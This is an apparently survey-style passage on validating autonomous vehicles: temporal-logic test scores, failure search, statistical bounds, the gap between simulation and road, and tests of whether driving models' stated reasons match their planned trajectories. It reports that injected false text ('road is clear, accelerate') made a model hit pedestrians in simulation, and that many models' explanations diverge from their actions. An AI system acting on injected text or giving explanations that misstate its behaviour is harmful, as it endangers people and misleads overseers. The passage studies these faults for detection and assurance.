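ROVER's scores measure the margin by which a run satisfies (positive) or breaks (negative) a formula in signal temporal logic. The scores therefore differ for a vehicle that stops 14 m before the crossing and one that stops 1 cm before it, whereas a pass or fail verdict would be the same for both. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2020) uses the same kind of score to generate tests.

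The safety requirement at the crossing could be

**G**(pedestrian at the crossing → *d* > 0)

where **G** means "at every moment" and *d* is the distance from the front of the vehicle to the crossing. A requirement that must always hold is only as good as its worst moment, so the score is the smallest value of *d* while the pedestrian is there. At 40 km/h it is about +14 m in good light and +6 m at night. At 50 km/h it is +7 m and −1 m. The loss of 8 m at night is visible at both speeds, although only the 50 km/h run fails.

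A different formula tests whether the rule describes the vehicle:

**G**((pedestrian at the crossing and *d* < 30) → **F**₍₀,₀.₅₎ braking)

Here **F** with its subscript means "at some moment in the next half second". All 60 night runs fail this requirement if the monitor uses the pedestrian's true position from the simulator. They all pass if it uses the vehicle's own object list and that list contains no pedestrian until the vehicle is 22 m away. Evaluating the formula on both sets of data therefore shows that the planner follows the rule and that perception fails in the dark.

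Klampfl and Wotawa's monitor assumes that perception is correct, so on a real vehicle it would miss this kind of fault. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, reaches a similar conclusion about rule-based checks.

### Rules learned from failed tests

A program can look for a rule that describes the failed runs. A decision tree fitted to the runs with someone at the crossing would probably produce "if it is night and the speed is above 45 km/h, the vehicle stops late". The 45 is only the midpoint between the two highest speeds in the grid, 40 and 50 km/h. Based on the vehicle's stopping distance, the real threshold is about 49 km/h, and engineers would need more runs between those two speeds to find it.

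In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) automate this process for systems that are slow to simulate. They train surrogate models to predict each test's score, and use whichever surrogate has the smallest error. If the prediction is 8 and the typical error is 2, the program records a pass without running the test. If the prediction is −1 with the same error, the test could pass or fail, so the program runs it and retrains the surrogates. A rule learner then turns all the results into statements of the form "if these conditions hold, then fail".

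On new random tests, the resulting rules were right 83% of the time on average. They correctly predicted 88% of the failures, and 72% of the tests they predicted to fail did fail. Rules learned from randomly chosen tests correctly predicted 83% of the failures, and 57% of the tests they predicted to fail did fail. Five of the six test systems were aircraft and control models from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin, including an autopilot for a propeller plane, and the sixth managed traffic on a computer network. The method might work as well on a driving system, but these figures are no evidence that it would, because none of the test systems was a road vehicle.

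Jodat and colleagues mainly wanted to find spurious failures, which come from unreasonable tests rather than faults in the system. One learned rule was that the autopilot fails to reach its altitude if the nose points down and the throttle is nearly closed for the first 300 seconds. According to the aircraft's handbook, no plane of this type could climb in that state. The equivalent at a crossing would be a pedestrian who steps out 3 m in front of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h. Engineers should be careful about discarding such a run, because a vehicle that had slowed for a blocked view might have avoided the collision.

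Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, search directly for descriptions of failures. Their program generates 1,000 random temporal logic formulas, each of which restricts how other road users move or how large the sensor errors are. It simulates runs that satisfy each formula and scores a formula highly if its runs end in a collision and are likely to occur. It then uses genetic programming to combine and alter the best formulas over 30 rounds.

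In one scenario, the tested car turned left across the path of an oncoming car. The program found that a crash followed in 99.4% of runs in which the oncoming car signaled a turn and then drove straight. An engineer reading that rule can immediately see that the tested car relies too much on turn signals.

In another scenario, the car started 35 m from a crossing at 11.7 m/s (42 km/h) while a pedestrian walked towards its lane at 1.5 m/s. Under the best formula, the car hit the pedestrian in 100% of runs. The formula fixes the pedestrian's acceleration at 0.019 m/s² in one direction and −0.026 m/s² in the other, which amounts to walking at a steady pace. The collision came after about 3.0 seconds, roughly the time the car needs to cover 35 m without slowing down. The most likely failure the program found therefore involves ordinary pedestrian behaviour, which should concern the car's developers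 more than a failure that requires unusual behaviour.

The formula requires exact acceleration values at every moment, so as an explanation it has perfect precision but almost no coverage. Engineers could reasonably guess from it that the car hits pedestrians who walk steadily, but they would have to test a range of steady paces before relying on that broader explanation.

### Searching for failures and keeping the fair ones

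Random tests waste most of their runs on easy situations. Once each run has a score, falsification can search for the lowest score, and any run with a negative score is a counterexample. Hekmatnejad and colleagues point out that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system like this satisfies its specification. So if the lowest score a search finds is +2 m, that does not prove the vehicle always stops in time.

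*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that searches for failures around near misses. Foresee takes a run without a collision and predicts where the vehicle's path came close to another road user's. It then repeats that part of the run with small changes, replacing the nearest road user with a different model or altering its steering. In the CARLA simulator, it found 38% more failures than an earlier failure predictor and 129% more than choosing moments at random.

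Foresee can nevertheless produce failures that should not count against the vehicle. Naziri and colleagues consider the changed runs realistic because CARLA allows them, but the tool picks another car's steering angle at random from the full range CARLA accepts, up to full lock. Few vehicles could avoid a car that suddenly swerves into them at close range.

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) trains another car by trial and error to provoke collisions with the driving system being tested. The car is rewarded only for valid collisions, in which it kept a safe distance when it cut in or braked. A second search then replays its successful manoeuvres from different starting positions and speeds. With this search, the tool found 60% to 70% more valid failures than with the trained car alone. For each driving system tested, it grouped about 200 failures into about 12 patterns, few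 enough for an engineer to review.

The validity rules can be too strict. One of them rejects a collision if the other car accelerated while behind the tested vehicle, which makes sense when that car then hits the tested vehicle from behind. But the printed formula covers any moment before the crash. If the other car accelerates from behind, overtakes and later brakes at a fair distance, the formula discards the collision even if the tested vehicle was at fault.

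Hekmatnejad and colleagues let the surrounding cars move at random and keep only the runs in which the tested vehicle breaks the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, go further and require proof that the tested vehicle could have avoided the crash, so developers cannot blame a planner's failure on an impossible test. A language model translates a description such as "a car cuts in at a short gap" into temporal logic and corrects any errors a checker finds. Each clause states which road user it may move. The program first works out the attacking car's movement, assuming the tested vehicle does not react. It then holds that movement fixed and searches for a way the tested vehicle could avoid the crash by responding only once the attack is observable.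 In one example, braking at 2.8 m/s² was enough.

The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 pre-crash situation types that the public data could express. Learned planners failed more often in the generated scenarios than in the original scenes. The checker enforces who may move and who may react to whom, but people still have to confirm that the formula matches the situation they intended.

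### How many passes are enough

Suppose that a vehicle passes every test. Let *p* be the true probability that it fails in a randomly chosen encounter. The probability that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If this is below 5%, an unbroken run of passes would be very surprising for a vehicle that fails at rate *p* or more, so the testers can rule out such rates with 95% confidence. The number of passes they need is

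*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2.9957 / 0.0010005, or 2,995 passes. For 1 in a million it gives about 3 million. For small rates, the answer is always close to 3/*p*.

A single failure raises the number of tests needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 from 2,995 to about 4,740. If the engineers change the software in response, they have to start the tests again, because the earlier ones were run on a different program.

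The same arithmetic explains Kalra and Paddock's estimate, which Klampfl and Wotawa cite, that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles to demonstrate their safety. Three divided by 275 million is about 1.1 per 100 million, close to the number of road deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. Schallau and Naujokat call purely statistical arguments infeasible in practice because developers would have to repeat the driving for every new model or software update.

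Occupied crossings are more common than deaths, so testing enough of them is less impractical. If a vehicle meets 20 occupied crossings an hour, 3 million encounters would take 150,000 hours of driving. A thousand vehicles driving ten hours a day would finish in 15 days, but they would already have to be on public roads, encountering real pedestrians.

The bound depends on two conditions. The tests must be independent, which repeated runs of one scenario are not. If a simulator always produces the same result from the same settings, 3,000 repeats tell the testers no more than one. The tests must also be a random sample of the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. The 400-run grid does not meet this condition. Late stops made up 12 of its 240 runs with someone at the crossing, or 5%, but only because the engineers gave each speed and light level an equal share. On real roads, the failure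 rate is

*p* = Σ *wᵢ* *fᵢ*

where *wᵢ* is the share of real encounters that belong to condition *i* and *fᵢ* is the failure rate in that condition. If night-time encounters at about 50 km/h make up 0.5% of the total and the vehicle always stops late in them, its overall failure rate is 0.5%. On an unlit main road the same vehicle might fail far more often.

### Why runs from a search do not count

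A search for failures violates both conditions by design. The choice of each run depends on earlier results, so the runs are not independent, and the search concentrates on situations that are rare on the road.

Failures found by a search do not give a failure rate. Corso and Kochenderfer's formula caused a collision in 100% of crossing runs. When they sampled the pedestrian's movements and the sensor errors at random, with twice the normal spread, the car crashed in 13% of runs. Neither figure shows how often the car would hit pedestrians in traffic, because both come from deliberately altered conditions.

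Passing 3,000 hard tests found by a search is better evidence than passing 3,000 ordinary ones only if the search covered the conditions in which the vehicle fails. Suppose again that night-time encounters at about 50 km/h make up 1 in 200 of the total and that the vehicle always stops late in them. A random sample of 3,000 real encounters would include about 15 of them, and the chance of including none is about 3 in 10 million. Foresee changes other road users but not the lighting, so if it started from daytime near misses, it could run 3,000 tests with none at night. Applying the formula to those passes would wrongly put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000, when the true rate is 1 in 200.

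Testers can oversample dangerous conditions and still estimate the failure rate on the road by using importance sampling. They draw runs from a distribution they choose, and weight each failure by the probability of that run on the road divided by its probability in the tests. If 10% of real encounters happen at night but 50% of test encounters do, each night-time failure counts as one fifth of a failure. This works only if the testers know both distributions. They rarely know how likely a genetic or trained search was to pick a given run, so they usually cannot calculate the weights for runs found that way.

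Development teams need both search-based testing and random sampling, and should keep the results separate. The search finds faults to repair. A separate random sample, drawn after the repairs, is then used to estimate how often the repaired vehicle fails.

### From the simulator to the road

Even a perfect random sample of simulated encounters can bound the failure rate only in the simulator. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how well simulated results carry over to a real vehicle. They built a detailed digital copy of part of a test track in California and simulated a vehicle turning right as a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. The researchers then repeated selected cases on the track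 with the real vehicle and a pedestrian dummy.

Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one run the vehicle hit the dummy. The track tests were safe for 93.3% of the cases that were safe in simulation. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing which cases to test on the track.

In the remaining 6.7% of runs, which matter most for assurance, the simulator showed safe behaviour but the real vehicle did not behave safely. That percentage could come from as few as one run in 15, in which case the true rate could be as high as 28%. It also comes from one awkward manoeuvre with a hesitant pedestrian, so it is weak evidence about ordinary driving. But even a much lower rate of mismatch would far exceed a bound of 1 in a million. After 3 million simulated passes, the main uncertainty is how often the simulator is wrong, rather than how often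 the vehicle fails in it.

Fremont and colleagues also found that the vehicle's software sometimes behaved slightly differently across simulated runs with identical settings, though the differences between simulation and track were larger.

Some gaps come from what a simulator leaves out. Humeniuk and colleagues used a two-dimensional highway in which the tested vehicle received every car's position and speed directly, and Zeng and colleagues generated movements on a map without camera images. Both methods can find faults in planning, but neither could have found the late stops at night, which occur because cameras capture less detail in the dark.

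CARLA produces camera images, but its darkness is an approximation too. The 12 late stops might come from badly simulated headlights, and the vehicle might also have trouble at dusk that the simulator does not reproduce. Engineers would have to test the vehicle on a track after dark, with a dummy at the crossing, and measure how far away it starts to brake. They should also repeat some of the runs that passed, because repeating only the 12 failures could identify false alarms but not dangers missing from the simulation.

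## Testing whether a stated reason determines the trajectory

Scenario tests change the road situation and record how the vehicle responds. With a vision-language-action model, testers can also change the stated reason, because the model writes the reason before planning the trajectory. A reason such as "pedestrian in the crosswalk, so slow down" implies that the vehicle will slow down and that the pedestrian is the cause. Testers can check whether the vehicle slows by looking at the planned trajectory, but the cause is harder to check because a model that slowed for the car ahead would produce the same trajectory.

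### Editing the reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues test four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. AutoVLA writes out its reasoning and then outputs coded movements in the same sequence. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 each write one sentence linking a cause to an action, which a separate trajectory generator takes as input along with the images. Alpamayo-1.5 also had extra training by trial and error. ORION answers several questions about the scene and passes its planner a numerical summary instead of the text.

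The researchers ran each model on a scene and recorded its reason and trajectory. They then edited the reason, fed it back with the same images and random seed, and recorded the new trajectory. Some edits removed the content by deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. Others changed the decision by negating it, swapping in one from another scene, or having a language model rewrite it. One rewrite turned "nudge right" for a truck blocking the left side into "nudge left" for a truck blocking the right.

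Even a harmless change of wording can shift a trajectory slightly, so the researchers subtract the effect of a paraphrase:

Δ = *D*(*a*ₑ, *a*₀) − *D*(*a*ₚ, *a*₀)

Here *a*₀, *a*ₑ and *a*ₚ are the trajectories from the original, edited and paraphrased texts, and *D* is the average distance between corresponding points on two trajectories. If an edit moves the trajectory by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2 m, Δ is 0.7 m.

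The tests used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 real driving events from Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV dataset, with three random seeds. The table gives the mean Δ in metres. For scale, the last column gives the change when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Other scene's decision | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
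| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Deleting the text affects the trajectories of AutoVLA and ORION more than changing the decision it states. For ORION, changing the decision has no more effect than paraphrasing the text. For Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, deleting the reason makes almost no difference, but each of the three changes of decision moves the trajectory 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras does.

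Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled. That may be too harsh for Alpamayo-1.5, because blanking the cameras is a drastic change to compare against. A rewritten decision moved the end of its trajectory 2.1 m further than a paraphrase did, which could determine whether a vehicle stops before a crossing or on it. A bigger limitation is that *D* ignores direction. If an edit changed "stop" to "proceed" and the vehicle braked harder, Δ would still be large.

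Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, measured the direction of the effect in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, they replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reason with one about a pedestrian, and the distance it planned to cover in the next two seconds fell by 0.35 m on average. Text calling for acceleration raised that distance by 0.08 m. These effects add up as the vehicle drives. When they inserted text about a car ahead at every step, the vehicle travelled 20 m less than usual in 5.9 seconds. CARLA's images differ from the real ones Alpamayo learned from, which may give the text more influence than it would have on a real road, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the measured effects as upper bounds.

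ORION's text also affected its trajectory, but apparently not through the text's meaning. One of ORION's explanations for braking shortened the planned distance by 0.44 m. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m, and repetitions of the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 m.

### Removing the object from the images

If a model slows because of a pedestrian, removing the pedestrian from the images should change both the reason and the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues tested this on AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. They found the object each reason named, marked it in every camera view, and used an image-editing model to replace it with background. They chose an editor that also removes shadows and reflections, and discarded scenes where traces remained, such as the glow of a deleted car's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for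 AutoVLA.

The new reasons no longer cited the missing object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. The trajectories did not always change when the reasons did. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text output first gave a stopped truck as the reason to nudge right. With the truck removed, the text gave another vehicle as the reason to nudge left, but the trajectory stayed about the same.

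An unchanged trajectory is not always evidence against the stated reason, because something else in the scene, such as a red light, may also be enough to stop the vehicle.

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, disturbed the images less selectively. They blurred the front camera's view, covered a tenth of it, and compared Alpamayo-R1's outputs before and after. In 38 of 265 runs (14.3%), the trajectory changed but the reason stayed the same. They call these silent failures, since someone reading only the reasons would miss the change. In another 221 runs both changed, which they classify as faithful. That label is too generous, because changing only the random seed produced a different explanation in 88 of 100 clips. Many reasons would probably have changed even if the images had not been altered, so the test needs a control like the paraphrase.

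### Comparing the statement with the plan

A simpler test is to check whether the trajectory carries out the stated manoeuvre, without intervening on the model. The difficult part is deciding which manoeuvre the trajectory's list of points represents.

The left-or-right comparison described at the start may have this problem. In that comparison, Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example where the model's stated action was to nudge left around a rubbish bin, but the trajectory ended 6.6 m to the right of the vehicle's initial heading because the road bent right. Relative to the lane, the vehicle had moved left as stated, from 0.96 m right of centre to 0.54 m left of it. If Manalu and colleagues measured the endpoint from the initial heading, bends in the road probably explain some of the 84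 mismatches. AutoVLA's result is less vulnerable, because its "left" and "right" trajectories ended about 7 m apart at the median.

Mayumu and colleagues found no lateral mismatches in Alpamayo-R1's lane keeping and nudges, though their published criteria cover only stopping, slowing and turning. They found many mismatches in speed. In 37.9% of cases where the model's explanation described a stop, the trajectory did not end with a speed below 0.5 m/s, the threshold for a stop. An Alpamayo trajectory covers 6.4 seconds, and braking gently from 50 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 6.9 seconds, so some of these vehicles may still have been braking when the trajectory ended.

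Their headline figure, that reasoning matched reality only 42.5% of the time, needs similar care because it averages the match between statement and action with a score for naming the relevant objects. The sentence omitted a pedestrian in 94 of 282 runs, but the criterion counts anyone within 15 m to the side and 30 m ahead or behind. That includes people on the pavement behind the car, whom a one-sentence reason for slowing down need not mention.

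### The say-do gap

Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, avoid the problem of bends by reading only speed. Their fixed rule takes the planned positions at half-second intervals over the next three seconds. It compares the average speed in the last half-second with the current speed, and assigns the first label that fits:

1. Stop, if the final speed is below 0.5 m/s.
2. Slow, if the final speed is more than 1 m/s below the current speed.
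3. Accelerate, if it is more than 1 m/s above the current speed.
4. Keep, in all other cases.

The say-do gap is the share of frames on which this label differs from the stated decision:

gap = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[Φ(*aₜ*) ≠ *dₜ*]

*N* is the number of frames, *dₜ* the decision stated at frame *t*, *aₜ* the planned trajectory and Φ the rule. The bracket is 1 if the two differ and 0 otherwise.

In one of their examples, MindDrive, an earlier model, turns towards a pedestrian who is crossing. In all five frames shown, its stated intention was to maintain a slow or moderate speed, but its planned trajectory accelerated, and the vehicle hit the pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last frame. Suppose that in such a frame the vehicle is moving at 5 m/s and plans to cover 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6 m in successive half-seconds. The last step gives a speed of 3.6 / 0.5 = 7.2 m/s, which is 2.2 m/s above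 the current speed. The rule classifies this plan as "accelerate" and the statement as "keep", so the frame counts as a mismatch. If the plan had held 5 m/s, it would have matched the statement, but the vehicle might still have hit the pedestrian.

The table compares the stated speed decision with the planned trajectory and the vehicle's actual motion. SimLingo, another earlier model, generates commentary on its own driving.

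| Model | Routes | Mismatch with plan | Mismatch with motion driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | 219 | 83.5% | 69.6% |
| MindDrive | Ten-route subset | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| SimLingo | Ten-route subset | 59.6% | 19.4% |
| Commit2Drive | Ten-route subset | 1.8% | 52.4% |

MindDrive's gap depends partly on how one reads "maintain". On 15,360 of its 24,317 frames, its stated action was to maintain speed but its plan accelerated. These frames make up about three quarters of its mismatches. Nguyen and colleagues interpret "maintain speed" below 5 m/s as an intention to speed up, so they would not count a vehicle pulling away from a standstill as a mismatch. When the only distinction is whether to yield (stop or slow), MindDrive's gap was 19.8%. This is little better than the roughly 24% expected by chance if its statements and plans were unrelated but each called for yielding as often as they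 do now.

### How Commit2Drive ties the plan to the decision

Commit2Drive's decision consists of a label and a target, such as "slow to 4 m/s", which a lookup table turns into a code for the planner. Each recorded scene contains only one decision, so a planner could imitate the recording perfectly while ignoring the code. Zhang and colleagues therefore created a trajectory for each other decision by changing the speed along the recorded path, and left out any that collided with traffic or broke one of their traffic rules. The planner then had to learn different trajectories for the same scene, and only the decision indicated which one to produce. Without the added trajectories, the gap rose from 2.0% to 25.0%.

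The low gap is partly expected, since the rule that measures it also supplied the training labels. The researchers got a stronger result by replacing the decision with each of the alternatives. Commit2Drive's trajectory followed the replacement on at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. MindDrive's decision selects one of seven candidate trajectories, but all seven had the same label on 86% of frames.

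The 52.4% mismatch with the vehicle's actual motion remains because the vehicle replans continually. It may plan to slow down, then replace that plan before carrying out much of it. This figure is more relevant to passengers because they experience the motion, not the plan. SimLingo has a much lower mismatch with actual motion, even though its statements often contradict its own plans.

The planner can also take decisions from written rules. Zhang and colleagues added one rule that stops or slows the vehicle at a red light and another that stops it when a collision is near. The rules produced 7,375 decisions in one run on the ten routes, and the planner's trajectory matched 7,372 of them. For those steps, the written rule explains the choice of speed. The driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, fell from 53.09 to 51.57. A drop that small on ten routes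 could easily be due to chance, since the researchers estimate that scores vary by about one point between runs even on the full set of routes. The experiment shows that the planner follows the rules, but not that they make it safer.

Nor does a small gap make a good driver. Commit2Drive completed only 55.91% of the 220 test routes within the time limit.

### When the tests disagree

Nguyen and colleagues found that ORION's stated intentions matched its speed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. Zhang and colleagues interpreted ORION's statements by a different method and found that the statements agreed with its plans on yielding barely more often than chance. Editing the text showed that its meaning had little effect on the trajectory. The agreement in the first test probably arose because the text and the trajectory both responded to the same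 images.

Alpamayo-1.5 did worse than ORION on agreement, with its statements and actions matching only 13% of the time at 10 to 20 m from a stopped car in its lane. One reason is that it brakes early, so by then it is barely moving while the text still calls for slowing down. But its trajectory does respond to the meaning of the text. Measuring only agreement would have made ORION's reasons look more trustworthy.

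No single test can establish that a stated reason is faithful. The reason and the trajectory may agree because they share a common cause. If editing the reason changes the trajectory, the text can influence the trajectory, but the original text may have made no difference, as the deletion result for Alpamayo-1.5 suggests. Removing an object from the scene shows whether the trajectory depends on it, but the object may affect the trajectory without affecting the text. A reason that passes all three tests is much better supported than one that passes only one, at least for scenes like those tested.

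### Training for consistent reasons

Training can improve a model's driving without improving its reasons. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared Alpamayo before and after training by trial and error on 200 samples. An annotator judged whether the reasons given before and after training differed in substance and whether each matched the scene. The trajectories often improved even where the reason stayed the same or got worse. The overall pattern was inconclusive, and a single annotator's judgement is weak evidence, but this result fits the finding that a model can plan well without relying on its text.

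Foutter and colleagues then trained a model to reason more consistently. It produces a scene description, a justification, a manoeuvre and a trajectory. A second model, called Pinocchio, checks five links:

- whether the description fits the images
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the manoeuvre follows from the justification
- whether the trajectory carries out the manoeuvre
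- whether the trajectory fits the justification

The driving model earns a reward for passing these checks and for staying close to the recorded trajectory. Pinocchio was trained on labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose labels matched those of the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the link.

On about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany, 61.4% of outputs passed all five checks, up from 27.7% before this training. Training on trajectories alone gave a lower pass rate, 43.4%, but a slightly smaller average trajectory error, 4.17 m compared with 4.32 m. Another method, which rewards reasons that resemble an expert's, reached 57.5%, and its descriptions matched the images more often. Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored all of these outputs, so any systematic error it makes would affect both the training and the scores.

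The researchers also inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model gave both a suitable reason and a matching trajectory in only 7.6% of them (about five scenes), and Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 4.6% (about three). The 1.6-fold improvement they report is therefore a difference of about two scenes.

Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model would always pass their five checks if the checks were perfect. But passing does not prove that a model is faithful. A model that names a pedestrian as its reason and plans a stop can pass all five even if it was responding to the brake lights ahead.

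### Monitoring mismatches while driving

While driving, a vehicle could also compare each stated reason with its planned trajectory and raise an alarm when they conflict. Yu and colleagues tested such monitors on 150 pairs of reasons and trajectories from Alpamayo-1.5. People first judged the reasons without seeing the trajectories. They found a third unreliable, mostly because the images did not support the stated reason. They judged 61 of 75 reasons for staying in the lane reliable, but only 16 of 42 reasons for changing lane.

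Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match the trajectory. Seven of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, although most mismatches were harmless.

The best monitor gave a language model the text, the trajectory and the vehicle's position relative to the lane. It caught 21 of the 26 mismatches, with four false alarms. It was less precise at detecting danger, flagging seven of the nine unsafe plans but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. Two simple monitors that ignored the text caught at most four of the nine unsafe plans.

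Checking speed is another obstacle, because the driving model makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds. One large language model took 3.75 seconds per check, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 52 m. A faster model that outputs only a verdict took 0.10 seconds but flagged 38 of the 91 safe plans. Requiring two alarms in a row made a small model's alarms much more accurate but reduced the share of mismatches it caught from 88% to 60%.

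These results also benefited from people removing the unreliable reasons beforehand, which would not happen in a vehicle. Yu and colleagues add that Nvidia has since released a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, which may behave differently.

### Acting on a wrong reason

Consistency checks test whether a stated reason accurately describes the model, but they cannot show whether it accurately describes the road or is safe to act on. In one of the unreliable cases, Alpamayo-1.5 generated text saying it would nudge left to overtake while a car was coming the other way. A trajectory that did this would have been consistent with the text, so a monitor that compares only the two would have approved it.

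A plan can be dangerous even when its stated reason is sound. Yu and colleagues collected 15 unsafe trajectories with reliable reasons from hazardous scenes, and five of the trajectories matched their reasons. A vehicle that states "slow for the pedestrian" can slow down as stated but not enough to be safe, like the one that follows the crossing rule at 60 km/h.

A wrong reason can do more harm when the trajectory follows the text more closely. Nguyen and colleagues placed real obstacles in the simulator and kept telling Alpamayo-1.5 that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The vehicle always stopped without this text, but with it the vehicle hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. It never hit a stopped car, perhaps because a car fills much more of the view. ORION would be harder to mislead in this way, but only because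 its reasons do not explain its driving.

Making the trajectory obey the model's statement is therefore risky unless the statement is at least as accurate as the trajectory. On recorded frames where MindDrive's statement and trajectory conflicted, Zhang and colleagues found that the statement was wrong in 71% of cases and the trajectory in 13%.

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) proposes adjusting the text's influence instead. Alpamayo's trajectory generator works in a few steps, and the method calculates each step twice, once with the reason (*u*ᵣ) and once without it (*u*₀). It then uses

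*u* = *u*₀ + *w*(*u*ᵣ − *u*₀)

where *w* = 1 leaves the model unchanged, a smaller *w* weakens the reason and a larger one strengthens it. Lowering *w* limits the damage from a false statement such as "the road is clear". It also weakens the reason's claim to explain the trajectory, and at *w* = 0 the text has no effect on the plan at all.

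## Using the evidence in a safety case and for approval

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, an argument and assumptions. The claim might be "the vehicle stops before an occupied crossing". Evidence is any record that bears on the claim, such as a proof or a set of test runs. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, and the assumptions are conditions the argument depends on but does not prove, such as dry roads.

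### A safety case for the crossing

Suppose a manufacturer claims that, on dry roads, in daylight and at up to 50 km/h, its vehicle stops in time in at least 99.9% of encounters with a pedestrian at a crossing who is in view from 30 m away or more. A neural network detects the pedestrian, and a short program of written rules decides when to brake. The manufacturer argues that the vehicle will stop in time if five narrower claims hold:

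- **Perception:** when the crossing is 30 m away, the software has detected the pedestrian, and it overestimates the distance by at most 5 m.
- **Planner:** whenever the software's facts satisfy the crossing rule, the planner orders braking.
- **Brakes:** the vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² or more, starting within half a second of the order.
- **Stopping distance:** a vehicle that brakes like this from 50 km/h stops within 25 m.
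- **Domain:** the vehicle drives itself only in daylight, on dry roads and at up to 50 km/h.

The stopping-distance claim is arithmetic, since the answer is 23 m. Each of the others has some probability *p* of failing in a given encounter. If a late stop requires at least one failure, then

P(late stop) ≤ *p*(perception) + *p*(planner) + *p*(brakes) + *p*(domain)

even if the failures tend to occur together. The manufacturer can therefore divide its allowance of 1 in 1,000, for example into 0.0007 for perception, 0.0001 for the brakes, 0.0002 for the domain and nothing for the planner.

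Under the zero-failure formula, the manufacturer needs about 4,280 random encounters without an error to show the perception figure with 95% confidence. But if three of the figures each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. To keep 95% confidence in the total, the manufacturer needs about 98.3% confidence in each, which raises the number of perception encounters to about 5,850.

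### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A solver's proof that the planner orders braking whenever the rule applies | The planner claim, completely | Whether the planner's facts are true; whether the solver's formulas match the program that runs |
| A sampled precision of at least 95% for the crossing rule | The planner claim, weakly | Exceptions in up to 5% of samples, 50 times the whole allowance |
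| A fidelity of 98% between a decision tree and a neural planner, if the vehicle used one | None of the claims | Whether the disagreements fall at occupied crossings |
| 2,995 random simulated encounters without a late stop | The overall claim, but only in the simulator | Whether the simulator's images, brakes and traffic match the road |

None of this shows that perception works on real roads, that worn brakes still deliver 6 m/s², or that the vehicle detects when rain starts. The manufacturer needs other evidence for these, such as track tests with a dummy, recorded drives that people have labelled independently, and brake measurements on older vehicles.

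No test can show that the list of claims is complete. For example, the overall claim does not cover a child who steps out from behind a parked van 10 m ahead, so the safety case needs a separate claim about hidden pedestrians.

### Doubts and grounds for rejection

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt an argument a defeater. One defeater here is that "pedestrian" may mean different things in different pieces of evidence. If the planner's list of pedestrians leaves out people pushing bicycles, the proof still holds, but the vehicle may not stop for them. Another is that two results may share an assumption. A proof about the planner and a simulation that gives it perfect object positions can both succeed while perception is poor, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

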